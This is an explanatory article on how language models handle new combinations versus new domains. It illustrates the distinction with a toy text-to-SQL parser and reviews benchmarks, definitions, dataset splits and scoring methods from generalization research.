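# Compositional and domain generalization in language models: two kinds of out-of-distribution shift

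## What is the difference between a new combination and a new domain?

Compositional generalization and domain generalization are two ways a language system can handle input unlike its training examples. Compositional generalization means handling new combinations of parts that all occurred in training, as when someone who has only heard "the dog chases the cat" understands "the cat chases the dog". Domain generalization means handling inputs from a subject area, database or vocabulary absent from training, as someone must when reading a sailing manual for the first time. Researchers test language models for both, usually with different datasets and often for different reasons, and a system that is good at one isn't necessarily good at the other.

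To test a machine-learning system, researchers fit it to one set of examples, the training data, and then run it on examples they held back, the test data. The rule that divides a dataset into these two portions is called a split. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) write in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that random splits were the norm for decades. A random split makes the two portions "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), so whatever is common in the test data is also common in the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples drawn from a different distribution than the training examples, usually on purpose.

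Interest in OOD tests grew as i.i.d. scores became uninformative. On GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tests, scores rose from 60–70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Over the same period, many studies found that systems with excellent i.i.d. scores failed when the test data differed from the training data in topic, sentence length or how familiar words were combined.

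### A parser for one small database

Most of the direct evidence on how the two abilities relate comes from semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal expression, called a logical form, that a computer can run. In much of this work, the logical form is a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Researchers like the task because they can list and count the parts of a query, which is much harder with an essay or a chat reply.

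Take a university database with one table, `course`, whose columns are `title`, `teacher`, `day` and `credits`. These names make up its schema, meaning the tables and columns that a database contains (or, in a knowledge base, the classes and relations). A parser trains on four questions, each paired with the correct query:

| Training question | Query |
|---|---|
| Which courses does Smith teach? | `SELECT title FROM course WHERE teacher = 'Smith'` |
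| Which courses meet on Friday? | `SELECT title FROM course WHERE day = 'Friday'` |
| How many courses does Jones teach? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM course WHERE teacher = 'Jones'` |
| Which courses meet on Monday and carry four credits? | `SELECT title FROM course WHERE day = 'Monday' AND credits = 4` |

A real parser would need far more examples, but four are enough to show the differences. Now add an airline's database, absent from training, with a table `flight` and columns `number`, `origin` and `weekday`. Four test questions cover the possibilities:

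| Kind of test | Question | Correct query |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Which courses does Jones teach? | `SELECT title FROM course WHERE teacher = 'Jones'` |
| New combination | How many courses does Smith teach on Friday? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM course WHERE teacher = 'Smith' AND day = 'Friday'` |
| New domain | Which flights leave from Denver? | `SELECT number FROM flight WHERE origin = 'Denver'` |
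| Both | How many flights leave from Denver on Friday? | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM flight WHERE origin = 'Denver' AND weekday = 'Friday'` |

The question about Jones is easy because its query is a training query with one name swapped for another. A parser can store whole queries as templates and learn which words to put in the gaps. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) built a system that does this. It cannot produce a query whose template it has not stored, yet it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets because the same queries recur in the data. In their own collection of student questions about courses, 4,570 questions came down to 211 distinct queries once they replaced names with placeholders. A random split of such data puts many of the same queries in both the training and test sets.

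The template system fails when asked how many courses Smith teaches on Friday, because no training query counts courses under two conditions. But every word of the question and every piece of the query appeared in training. To answer, the parser must have learned what each piece contributes on its own: "how many" maps to `COUNT(*)`, "teach" to the `teacher` column, and "on Friday" to the `day` column, while `AND` joins any two conditions. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues considered a similar case, with a Professor Smith and courses that meet on Fridays. When they divided their datasets so that no query appeared in both the training and test sets, the leading systems of 2018 struggled, including those that did very well on random splits.

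The Denver question is difficult for a different reason. Its query has the same structure as the first training query, which selects a column from a table under one condition, but the vocabulary is new. Nothing in the parser's training connects "leave from" with a column called `origin`. The parser has to take the new schema as input and match the question's words to the names in it, which requires knowledge of English that it could not have learned from four questions about courses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) observed in *Spider* that most earlier parsers took no schema as input, because they were trained and tested on a single database. Such a parser has no way to detect that a table called `flight` exists.

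The last question in the table requires both the matching and the recombining, but it is not wholly new. `SELECT`, `COUNT` and even "Friday" carry over from the courses examples. Some material nearly always carries over when a parser moves to another database.

Rai, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the two terms in the same way in *Improving Generalization in Language Model-Based Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*. In their example of compositional generalization, a parser that can count the heads of a department and count people older than 56 should also be able to count department heads older than 56. Going from questions about entertainment to questions about flights is a change of domain. The usual dataset splits also follow this distinction. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes random splits, splits that place each query in either the training set or the test set but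 not both, and splits that do the same with each database.

### Scoring an answer

Researchers mostly use two scores, exact match and execution accuracy. Under exact match, a predicted query is correct if it has the same form as the reference query. Yu and colleagues compare the queries clause by clause and ignore order within a clause, so `SELECT title, day` matches `SELECT day, title`. For execution accuracy, researchers run both queries and compare the results.

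Exact match can reject a correct query, while execution accuracy can accept a wrong one. If the reference contains `credits > 3` and the parser writes `credits >= 4`, the two are equivalent for whole-number credits, but the prediction fails exact match. If the parser omits the day condition when it counts Smith's Friday courses, and all of Smith's courses happen to meet on Friday, the count is still right and the wrong query passes on execution accuracy.

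Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, ran the predictions of 21 systems on many randomly generated databases, chosen so that a wrong query would probably give a different result from the right one on at least one of them. By this check, exact match had a false-negative rate (correct queries marked wrong) of 2.5% on average and 8.1% in the worst case. They also generated slightly altered queries to test the method, and execution on only one database failed to distinguish about 5% of these from the reference.

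Scoring errors of a few points matter mainly because they are unevenly spread across queries. Zhong and colleagues found exact match less reliable on more complex queries. Compositional tests often contain longer queries than the training set, so part of a drop in exact match on such a test may come from scoring errors.

### Why researchers came to care

Compositional tests go back to the question of how people can understand sentences they have never heard before. The standard answer is that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine, which is called the principle of compositionality. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to chatGPT*, trace the idea from the logician Gottlob Frege to the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose work helped turn it from a design rule for artificial languages into a hypothesis about the human mind.

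They also retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that already contains the modern test. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences. One speaker has memorized the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words and a rule for joining them. Nobody could tell the two apart by testing them on those hundred sentences. But if both are taught an eleventh name in a single sentence, only the speaker who has the rule will understand that name when it is combined with the other nine predicates.

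In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this line of thought to criticize neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and called this property systematicity. A system of symbols and rules explains it easily, because the same parts and the same rule produce both sentences. They argued that a neural network would have to learn each sentence separately, so one that handled the first might not handle the second. If a network did show systematicity, they said, it would merely be an implementation of a symbol system.

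The argument drew strong objections. David Chalmers pointed out that its first half, if sound, would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems, which all sides accept are possible. Robert Hadley noted that one can program a symbol system to be unsystematic too. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasizes that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant compositionality as a property of mental representations. A test score, however, is evidence about behavior, and a parser could count Smith's Friday courses correctly without having compositional representations.

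In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the philosophical challenge experimentally. A person who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice", and they wanted to know whether a network would do the same. They trained small recurrent networks from scratch on artificial navigation commands. The best network got 99.8% right on a random split, but when the test commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best result was 20.8%. Such networks are now outdated, but the dispute they revived continues. In 2024, Russin and colleagues judged that modern networks had plausibly met the behavioral part of the challenge, while *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

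Domain tests have a more practical origin. By 2018, some parsers scored above 80% in exact match on well-known datasets, each built around a single database. Somebody with a different database would have to write and label a new set of questions before the parser could answer any. Yu and colleagues wanted a test closer to real use, with databases the parser had not been trained on.

The same practical concern can motivate both kinds of test, without any assumption about how humans think. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, studied questions about Freebase, a public knowledge base with 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. They argued that no training set could cover what users might ask of it, because there are too many topics and the possible combinations multiply. Labeling users' questions as they arrive does not solve the problem, because in each round the system would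 still fail users on whatever the labels did not yet cover. So a usable system has to handle new combinations of familiar relations as well as relations it has never seen.

### The two among six kinds of generalization

To organize research on generalization, Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers, containing 619 experiments, from the main archive of research on language processing. They selected papers that used "generalization" or "generalize" (in either spelling) in the title or abstract. Their taxonomy sorts each experiment by its motive, the type of generalization, the kind of data shift, the source of that shift, and the stage of training or testing at which the shift occurs.

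The GenBench project divides generalization into six types, two of which are compositional and domain generalization. The others are generalization across tasks, generalization across languages, robustness (not relying on accidental patterns in the training data) and structural generalization, which the project's website describes as getting grammatical forms right regardless of whether the model can interpret them. Cross-domain studies were the most common, at more than 30% of the total, followed by robustness, cross-task and compositional studies.

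The taxonomy defines compositional generalization much as above, as recombining learned elements to map new inputs to correct outputs. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that "domain" has no precise definition, and they use it to cover differences in topic, genre, formality and even dialect. The term is more precise in semantic parsing, because a new domain generally comes with a new, explicit schema.

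The taxonomy separates the type of generalization from the kind of data shift, which is defined statistically. The probability of an input *x* paired with its correct output *y* is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how common the input is and p(y|x) is the probability that *y* is the correct output for it. In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes between training and test. In a label shift, only p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different correct output. In a full shift, both change. Two further labels cover experiments with several shifts at once and experiments whose designers assumed a shift without checking for one.

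For the small parser, "How many courses does Smith teach on Friday?" is a covariate shift because the question is new but the correct way to translate it has not changed. Moving to the airline database is also only a covariate shift if the input includes the schema. If the parser sees only the question, "How many are there on Friday?" has one correct query for courses and another for flights, so p(y|x) changes along with p(x). Hupkes and colleagues describe the same remedy, adding the missing context to the input, in general terms. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, so the input has to include the kind of product. A new combination and a new domain can therefore be the same kind of shift statistically. They differ in which parts of the test were missing from training, a difference the formulas above don't include.

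In the review, compositional studies often had cognitive motives, as expected, but practical motives were even more common. Hupkes and colleagues were doubtful about the practical motive because they knew of little evidence that more compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

A more serious obstacle to comparing the two abilities is that they are usually tested on different kinds of data. Most compositional studies in the review used fully generated examples, such as Lake and Baroni's commands, while cross-domain studies relied mainly on natural texts that already differed. If a model does worse on the compositional test, the cause could be the new combinations or the artificial language. Hupkes and colleagues found very few studies that compared results across sources of data. Text-to-SQL avoids part of this problem because researchers can build both tests from the same collection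 of questions and queries.

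## Can the line between the two be drawn precisely?

A definition that separates new combinations from new domains has to refer to the parts of the examples as well as the probabilities of the examples. Researchers have proposed at least three such definitions, which give the same answers in the clearest cases but different answers to questions as simple as those for the small parser.

### Three definitions

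Gu and colleagues draw the line using sets of schema items. Schema items are relations, classes and functions such as counting, but not entities (Smith, Denver) or literal values such as numbers. Let S(q) be the set of schema items in the logical form of a question q, and S(train) the set of schema items in all the training examples. A question is compositional if every item in S(q) is also in S(train) but its logical form does not occur in training. It is "zero-shot" if at least one item in S(q) is missing from S(train).

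For the small parser, S(train) contains the table `course`, its four columns and `COUNT`. Counting Smith's Friday courses requires nothing else, so that question is compositional. The Denver question is zero-shot because it needs `flight`, `number` and `origin`. Counting the Friday flights from Denver is also zero-shot, even though `COUNT` is familiar, because a single new item is enough to make a question zero-shot. If the university added a `room` column to `course`, a question about rooms would be zero-shot too, even though the parser trained on that subject area.

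A second definition compares distributions. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, describe each example by a list of attributes, each with one of several possible values. In a compositional shift, every value in the test data occurred in training, but some combinations of values did not. The probability of an input x given its attributes z, p(x|z), must also stay the same. Mahajan and colleagues worked with labeled images. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) has a similar definition for language models, which compares a training set with all recombinations of the values seen in training.

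The parser's questions fit this scheme with four attributes: what the query returns (titles or a count), the teacher (none, Smith or Jones), the day (none, Friday or Monday) and the credits (none or four). These values allow 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, and the training set contains four of them. The query for Smith's Friday courses is among the other 32. The Denver question falls outside the 36, because no training query returned flight numbers. But "Which courses does Jones teach?" is also a new combination under this scheme, because the only training query about Jones returned a count. Gu and colleagues would treat it as familiar, because it differs from a training query only in the entity it names.

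With continuous attributes, researchers also have to decide how close to the training data a value must be to count as seen. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, apply the definition to world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. They count a factor, such as position, as familiar if all its test values lie within the training range and at least 95% of them pass each of two further checks of how typical they are. Under a stricter cutoff, some of the cases they classify as new combinations could count as new values instead.

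The third definition arranges the data in a grid with a row for each domain and a column for each class. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, apply it to images, such as a collection with six art styles as domains and 345 kinds of object as classes. If the training set has sketches of other objects and cats in other styles, but no sketches of cats, one cell is missing and the test measures compositional generalization. If the training set has no sketches at all, a whole row is missing and the test measures domain generalization.

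For the parser, the rows could be databases and the columns two tasks, listing and counting. A parser that had learned to list flights but had never counted any would face a missing cell. The small parser has seen no flight questions, so it faces a missing row. This is the attribute definition with two attributes, one of which is the domain. A dataset can therefore contain many domains and still mostly test new combinations. Wang and colleagues make this point about iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs that researchers use to study domain generalization.

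| Test question | By schema items | By four attributes | By grid of databases and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which courses does Jones teach? | Familiar | New combination | Familiar cell |
| How many courses does Smith teach on Friday? | New combination | New combination | Familiar cell |
| Which flights leave from Denver? | New item | New value | Missing row |
| How many flights leave from Denver on Friday? | New item | New value | Missing row |

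All three definitions separate the airline questions from the course questions. They differ only on the course questions, because Gu and colleagues leave out people's names and a grid this coarse leaves out the conditions in a query.

### What fixes the answer

The definitions differ in how they describe what is missing from training. Another question is where the missing information could come from. For a new combination, the training data and a rule of composition can together determine the right answer.

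For example, suppose a two-by-two table has 2 and 4 in the top row, and 6 and a missing number in the bottom row. If the row and column effects add, the missing number is 4 + 6 − 2 = 8. If they multiply, it is 4 × 6 ÷ 2 = 12. Both rules fit the three known numbers, so those numbers determine the fourth only if the rule is already known.

Mahajan and colleagues assume an additive rule. In their main example, photographs show waterbirds or landbirds against water or land, and the training set has no waterbirds on land. Under this rule, bird and background contribute separate terms to a score that determines how probable an image is. The score for the missing case is then the score for "waterbird on water" plus the score for "landbird on land" minus the score for "landbird on water". They prove that a model of this form can extend to any combination that can be written as a weighted sum of seen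 combinations, with weights that add up to 1. They also show that extension to other combinations is not guaranteed, even with the rule.

By this standard, the four training questions for the small parser are not enough. The only one that asks for a count is also the only one about Jones, so any weighted sum that includes counting also includes Jones. No sum gives a count of Smith's Friday courses. A learner who knew no English couldn't tell whether "how many" or "Jones" calls for `COUNT(*)`. Adding "Which courses does Jones teach?" would settle that, and adding "Which courses are there?" as well would allow a weighted sum that gives the count of Smith's Friday courses.

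In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) describe the dependence on a rule in general terms. They call an input "out-of-support" if it has zero probability under the training distribution, and treat "out-of-combination" inputs as a special case. They write that, without further assumptions, out-of-combination inputs may be just as hard as out-of-support inputs in general. They assume a more flexible version of the multiplication rule, under which the known blocks of a large table determine the missing block.

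Sometimes adding a single training example greatly changes how well a network generalizes. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained small linear networks on artificial worlds with three relations, where the third always equals the first followed by the second, just as a diagonal step equals a step east and then a step north. In one experiment the networks saw all three relations, but the diagonal steps joined different places from the east-then-north paths. The networks could therefore fit every fact without making the diagonal equal to the other two steps combined. Rydel then added one fact, a diagonal between the two ends of a known path. After further training, networks with one, two and three layers got 77.4%, 100% and 100% of the withheld diagonals right, compared with 10.9%, 3.2% and 2.6% for networks that trained equally long without the extra fact.

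The Denver question depends on the schema and on knowledge of English, so no such rule helps with it. A language model can acquire that knowledge of English in pretraining, when it trains on general text before being adapted to a task. If the airline had named its columns `c1`, `c2` and `c3`, even a fluent English speaker would need a description of the database or a look at its contents.

### When known parts are not enough

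The line between familiar and unfamiliar parts doesn't always match the line between answers that training can determine and answers that it can't. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a task fair if the training data are sufficient for a simple learner that works out each expression from its parts. The data are sufficient if they show every operation with every possible input at least once.

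Their small example has eight sentences, each an "if … then" statement about two truth values, where either "not" or an operator that does nothing is applied to the second value. Four of these sentences can be chosen for training so that "if … then" meets all four pairs of truth values and the other two operators each meet both "true" and "false". If the learner also sees the value of each part, this training data determines the values of the remaining four sentences, which makes the task fair. A fair task can still be hard, and the standard neural networks of 2019 failed on a larger one that was provably fair. That failure can be attributed to the networks, whereas failure on an unfair task may be due to the data.

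*Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, 2025) applies this idea to COGS, a benchmark in which models translate simple English sentences into logical forms, and to a revised version, ReCOGS. It compares two tasks that contain only known words. In one, a name such as "Paula" appears in training only in isolation, paired with its logical form, and the test sentences use it as a subject or object. Small networks without pretraining got 98% of these right on COGS and 92% on ReCOGS. In the other task, phrases like "beside the table" describe only objects in training ("Emma ate the cake beside the table") but describe subjects in the test ("The cake beside the table burned"). The same networks got 0% of these right on COGS and 1% on ReCOGS.

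The isolated name, Paula, is easy because its logical form has the same format as those of the other names, which do appear as subjects and objects. A network can therefore put Paula in the same category. Jabbar and colleagues removed this clue by giving Paula a logical form like a verb's. Paula was still in the training data, but nothing there connected it with the other names, and accuracy on ReCOGS for Paula as a subject fell from 92% to 3%.

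There is no similar clue for the phrases. Jabbar and colleagues argue that the training data leave open whether such phrases can describe subjects, and may even suggest that they can't. Real languages have restrictions like this. English allows both "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but it allows "the cat is asleep" and not "the asleep cat". Someone who has only seen an adjective after the verb can't tell whether it can also go before the noun.

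They then supplied the missing information in two ways. First, they added training sentences in which "beside" phrases describe subjects, while "in" and "on" phrases still described only objects. Accuracy rose from 4% to 87%. Second, they kept the original training data but used a pretrained model, T5-base, which reached 76%. T5-base had almost certainly read many sentences with such subjects, though not the benchmark's logical forms. So outside information can determine whether a model passes a test with no new words, just as it does for a new database.

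Not everyone accepts that the task is unfair. Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky taught adults an artificial language in which adjectives described only objects, and the adults then used them with subjects more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already have years of experience with language, and that the design of the second experiment does not rule out help from English. They seem right that the training sentences alone don't fix the answer, since any preference people have for one way of extending a pattern is something they bring to the data. The experiment is still a fair reason to want models with the same preference, but that is a separate question.

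*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the training data to contain all the parts and composition rules in the test. Whether this excludes the difficult task with the subject phrases depends on how one writes the grammar. If a single rule attaches a phrase to any noun, training has covered it, but if subjects and objects have separate rules, the rule for subjects is new.

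### Combined domains and longer sentences

SMCalFlow-CS is harder to classify because it involves both domains and combinations. *Compositional Generalization for Neural Semantic Parsing via Span-level Supervised Attention* (Yin, Fang and colleagues, 2021) built it from requests to a digital assistant. The training set has 24,763 requests to create calendar events and 641 about who works with whom in an organization. The test combines the two, as in "Add a meeting with my manager after lunch". A parser that has learned to schedule a meeting with Jean and to look up Jean's manager should be able to schedule a meeting with Jean's manager.

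Both domains are familiar, so this is mainly, but not purely, a compositional test. For "Set up meeting with Adam and his team", the program needs `List(·)` to join Adam and the team. Yin and colleagues count such structures, along with phrases like "Adam and his team", as new in the combined requests. If `List` counts as a part, some test requests contain a new part without belonging to a new domain.

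Yin and colleagues therefore added a few combined requests to the training set. A parser built on the pretrained model BERT got 33.6% of the combined test requests right with 16 of these examples and 71.3% with 128, while its score on single-domain requests stayed near 83%. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) describes the added examples as a source of "composition symbols", the pieces that join the two domains. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (2022) also includes a version with no combined requests in training. That version requires a parser to do more than recombine, so its scores don't measure quite the same thing.

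Longer inputs are hard to classify for another reason. COGS trains on sentences with up to two levels of nesting and tests on sentences with three to twelve, which is roughly like going from "Emma said that Ava slept" to much longer chains of the same kind. These chains are new combinations if sentences are described only by their parts. But if depth is also an attribute, a depth of seven is a new value, and the test does more than recombine what was in training. Length on its own raises the same problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022) includes a test on the 720 longest single-domain requests from SMCalFlow-CS, with the shorter ones used for training.

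Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, defines structural generalization as the ability to correctly evaluate every expression that a finite set of operations can produce, however deeply nested. The operations determine the answer at every depth, but a learner may still be unable to compute it. Wei argues that standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot learn to do this at unlimited depth, on the usual assumption that two classes of computational problems (TC⁰ and NC¹) are different. Adding information about the meanings of words wouldn't remove this limit, because it is a limit on computation. The argument doesn't rule out success at depth twelve, where the benchmark stops.

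Wei also points out that a compiler with hand-written rules would satisfy the definition without learning anything. In results Wei cites, hybrid systems, which get some of their rules from their designers, scored 70.8% on tests of new structures, compared with 40.6% for transformers. In Wei's view, the hybrids were solving an easier problem because they didn't have to learn how to compute the meaning of a nested expression. In that sense they too used information from outside the training data, even though the test involved no new domain.

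### What counts as an atom

All these judgments depend on a list of atoms, the smallest parts that a test's designers count. Suppose a parser has trained on queries with the columns `pet_type` and `student_age`, and a test question asks how old the pets are. The correct query is `SELECT pet_age FROM pets`, and the parser has seen the table `pets` in training.

| What counts as an atom | What is new in the query | Verdict |
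|---|---|---|
| Whole queries | The query | New part |
| Column names | `pet_age` | New part |
| Words within column names | Only the pairing of "pet" and "age" | New combination |
| Letters and symbols | Only their order | New combination |

Treating whole queries or single letters as atoms is useless in practice, because no combination would be new in the first case and almost no domain would be new in the second. Column names and words are both plausible choices, and a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces called tokens, may effectively determine which one applies. Rai and colleagues note that a model can use what it learned about "pet" and "age" in pretraining if its tokenizer splits `pet_age` into "pet", "_" and "age", but not if it splits the name into "pe", "t_a" and "ge". Gu and colleagues' parser represents the relation `architecture.venue.capacity` by averaging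 vectors for its three words, so an item that is new by their definition can consist of words that the parser knows well.

Using smaller atoms doesn't necessarily make the line easier to draw. A reader can infer much about the contents of `pet_age` from the words "pet" and "age", but nothing about the contents of `c1` from its letter and digit. A useful atom contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, and finding such atoms depends on the language and the database as much as on the dataset. Measuring compound divergence, which is how differently two datasets combine their atoms, also requires a list of atoms to start from.

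Netanyahu and colleagues re-describe inputs so that a value outside the training range becomes a new combination of parts seen in training. Suppose a system trained on numbers from 0 to 10 has to make a prediction for 12. The number 12 is outside the training range, but it can be described as "8 plus a difference of 4", and the training set included both 8 and pairs of numbers that differ by 4. The method works only if the true function has a suitable form in the new description, and this assumption supplies the information missing from the training data.

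### One scale or two kinds?

Some researchers place the two abilities on one scale. Gu and colleagues describe "levels" that each require more of a model, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) lists four steps: in-distribution, compositional, partly out-of-distribution and fully out-of-distribution. A test's place on the scale depends on whether one treats larger or smaller parts as atoms, which supports this view.

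But the amount of new material in a test evidently isn't a reliable guide to how hard the test will be. Networks trained from scratch got almost nothing right when familiar phrases described subjects, although the test had no new words. One of Gu and colleagues' parsers had a slightly higher exact-match score on questions with new schema items than on questions with new combinations of known ones.

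Hupkes and colleagues treat the two as separate types. The strongest case for a difference in kind is based on information. Some answers follow from the training examples and a rule of composition, while others need a fact that the examples don't contain. For a given learner and set of assumptions, that line can be sharp, as the proofs about weighted sums show. But it differs from the line between known and unknown words. For a network without pretraining, "The cake beside the table burned" belongs on the same side as the question about Denver.

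## How is a test built that contains only new combinations?

To test only new combinations, a designer must include every atom in the training set but withhold certain compounds, which are particular combinations of atoms. For the small parser, that means training on `COUNT(*)`, `teacher` and `day`, but never on a count with both conditions. A person can check four training queries by eye, but a dataset of thousands has too many compounds for that, and researchers have found increasingly systematic ways to decide which ones to withhold.

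### Choosing combinations by hand

The best-known example is SCAN, a set of navigation commands that Lake and Baroni introduced. Its grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. In one test, the training set contained every command for walking, running and looking, such as "run twice", but "jump" appeared only by itself. The test set contained the longer commands with "jump", and the best network got 1.2% of them right. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best network got 90.3% right.

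Both tests withhold the same kind of combination, so the gap must have another cause. Lake and Baroni point out that the action for turning left occurs in the answers to many other training commands, because "walk left" means a left turn followed by a step. The action for jumping occurs only in the answer to "jump". They also compared the network's internal representations of different commands, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The command most similar to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the command most similar to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network could carry out "jump" but had not learned that it is the same sort of word as "run". When the training set included 8 longer "jump" commands, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

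The "jump" test therefore also measures whether a network can tell a word's category from a single isolated use, as the COGS test with the name Paula does. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) proposed splits that avoid this problem by withholding combinations, such as "jump around right", whose words are all familiar from other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks generalized considerably better on these splits, but still not in a way that suggested they had learned the rules.

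*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applied the same approach to a larger fragment of English. It withheld 21 kinds of combination from training and tested each with 1,000 sentences. For example, "hedgehog" is a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). When a case depends on one critical word, that word appears in only one training example. Small networks without pretraining got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of those with withheld combinations.

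Eighteen of the 21 cases put a known word into a known sentence structure. The other three involve new structures: two kinds of deeper nesting, and phrases like "on the table" attached to subjects. The networks scored at or near zero on these three. Giving the networks 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped only with the known structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the 18 easier cases as filling in fixed templates. A model that got all 18 right and the other three wrong would score about 86%.

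When a designer picks the combinations by hand, a failure is fairly easy to interpret because readers know which combinations were missing from the training data. But the test covers only the gaps the designer thought of, and someone has to write a grammar to generate the data.

### Splitting by template

A template split works on existing data, including questions that people wrote. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replaced the names in each query with placeholders, grouped the queries that became identical, and randomly assigned each group, with all its questions, to training or test. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Oren, Herzig and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "What length is" and "How long is", each followed by the name of a river. Both questions have the same query, so they always fall on the same side of the split.

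The template split greatly lowered scores. One of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' networks, which could copy words from the question, fell from 71% on the usual split of GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, to 20% on the template split. On their own questions about university courses, it fell from 70% to 0%. There, 675 of its 705 answers were the same as another query in the dataset except for the names, so the network was mostly reusing whole queries. Oren and colleagues tried several remedies, including pretrained word representations and extra training on which words match which parts of a query. With the best of these, parsers still lost 62.2% of their i.i.d. accuracy on the template split of SQL datasets, compared with 84.6% without them.

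A template split guarantees that each whole query in the test is new, but it doesn't guarantee that the query's parts appear in training. The small parser's four training queries all have different templates, so a template split could put the question about Monday courses with four credits in the test set. Then `credits` and `AND` would be missing from training, and a test meant to contain only new combinations would also contain new vocabulary.

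Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, measured how often a test question needs an atom that never occurred in training. They used Spider, Yu and colleagues' collection of questions about many databases. The usual Spider test uses unseen databases, but they used the same databases for training and test. Even so, 30.3% of the test questions in their template split needed an unseen atom. T5-Base, the smaller of the two pretrained models they tested, got 53.9% of those questions right and 61.6% of the rest.

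The new vocabulary seems to make the test harder, but it doesn't explain most of the difficulty. T5-Base scored 82.0% on a random split of the same data and about 20 points lower on template-split questions with only familiar atoms. The two groups of template-split questions may also differ in other ways, such as length, so the 7.7-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of an unseen atom.

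### Splitting by length

Another simple method is to train on short examples and test on long ones. In SCAN's length split, the training commands need at most 22 actions and the test commands need 24 to 48. These longer commands contain new combinations, such as a phrase with "around" and "twice" joined to one with "opposite" and "thrice". But a network can also fail on them because it has never produced an answer that long.

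Lake and Baroni tried to separate the two causes by preventing the network from stopping before it reached the correct length. The best network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early accounted for much of the failure. Accuracy still fell from about 96% on commands with 24 actions to about 23% on those with 48. Years later, Shaw and colleagues found a similar pattern with T5, whose answers were rarely much longer than the longest in its training data.

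### Making the compounds as different as possible

Holding out one word, one template or one range of lengths changes one visible property of the data. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead compare all the compounds in the training and test sets. They aim to keep the atoms about equally frequent in both sets while making the distributions of compounds as different as possible. Google's 2020 blog post of the same title gives an example. If the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Greta Gerwig direct Goldfinger?", suitable test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Greta Gerwig produce Goldfinger?", as long as "produce" occurs elsewhere in training.

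They measure the difference between the compounds as follows. Let p be a compound's share of all compounds in the training set and q its share in the test set. The compound divergence is

D_C = 1 − Σ p^0.1 · q^0.9

where the sum runs over all the compounds. If the two sets have identical shares, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If they have no compound in common, each term contains a zero, so the divergence is 1.

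Suppose there are two compounds, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test. The terms are 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 ≈ 0.125 and 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.722. They add up to about 0.85, so the divergence is only about 0.15, even though the two compounds have swapped shares.

Keysers and colleagues chose the small exponent on p because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training than about how often. Suppose the test set is split evenly between two compounds. If training contains only one of them, the divergence is 0.46. If the other makes up just 1% of training, the divergence falls to 0.13. For atoms they use exponents of 0.5 and 0.5, which penalize differences in frequency more heavily. The swap from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 would then give a divergence of 0.4, far above their limit of 0.02 for atoms.

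Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) is a new dataset, generated so that atoms and compounds can be counted exactly. It contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies connected with them. Each question has a matching query in SPARQL, a language for querying knowledge bases. The atoms are the 443 rules that generate the questions and queries, and the compounds are combinations of rules within an example. A compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger compound gets little weight, because it would otherwise count twice.

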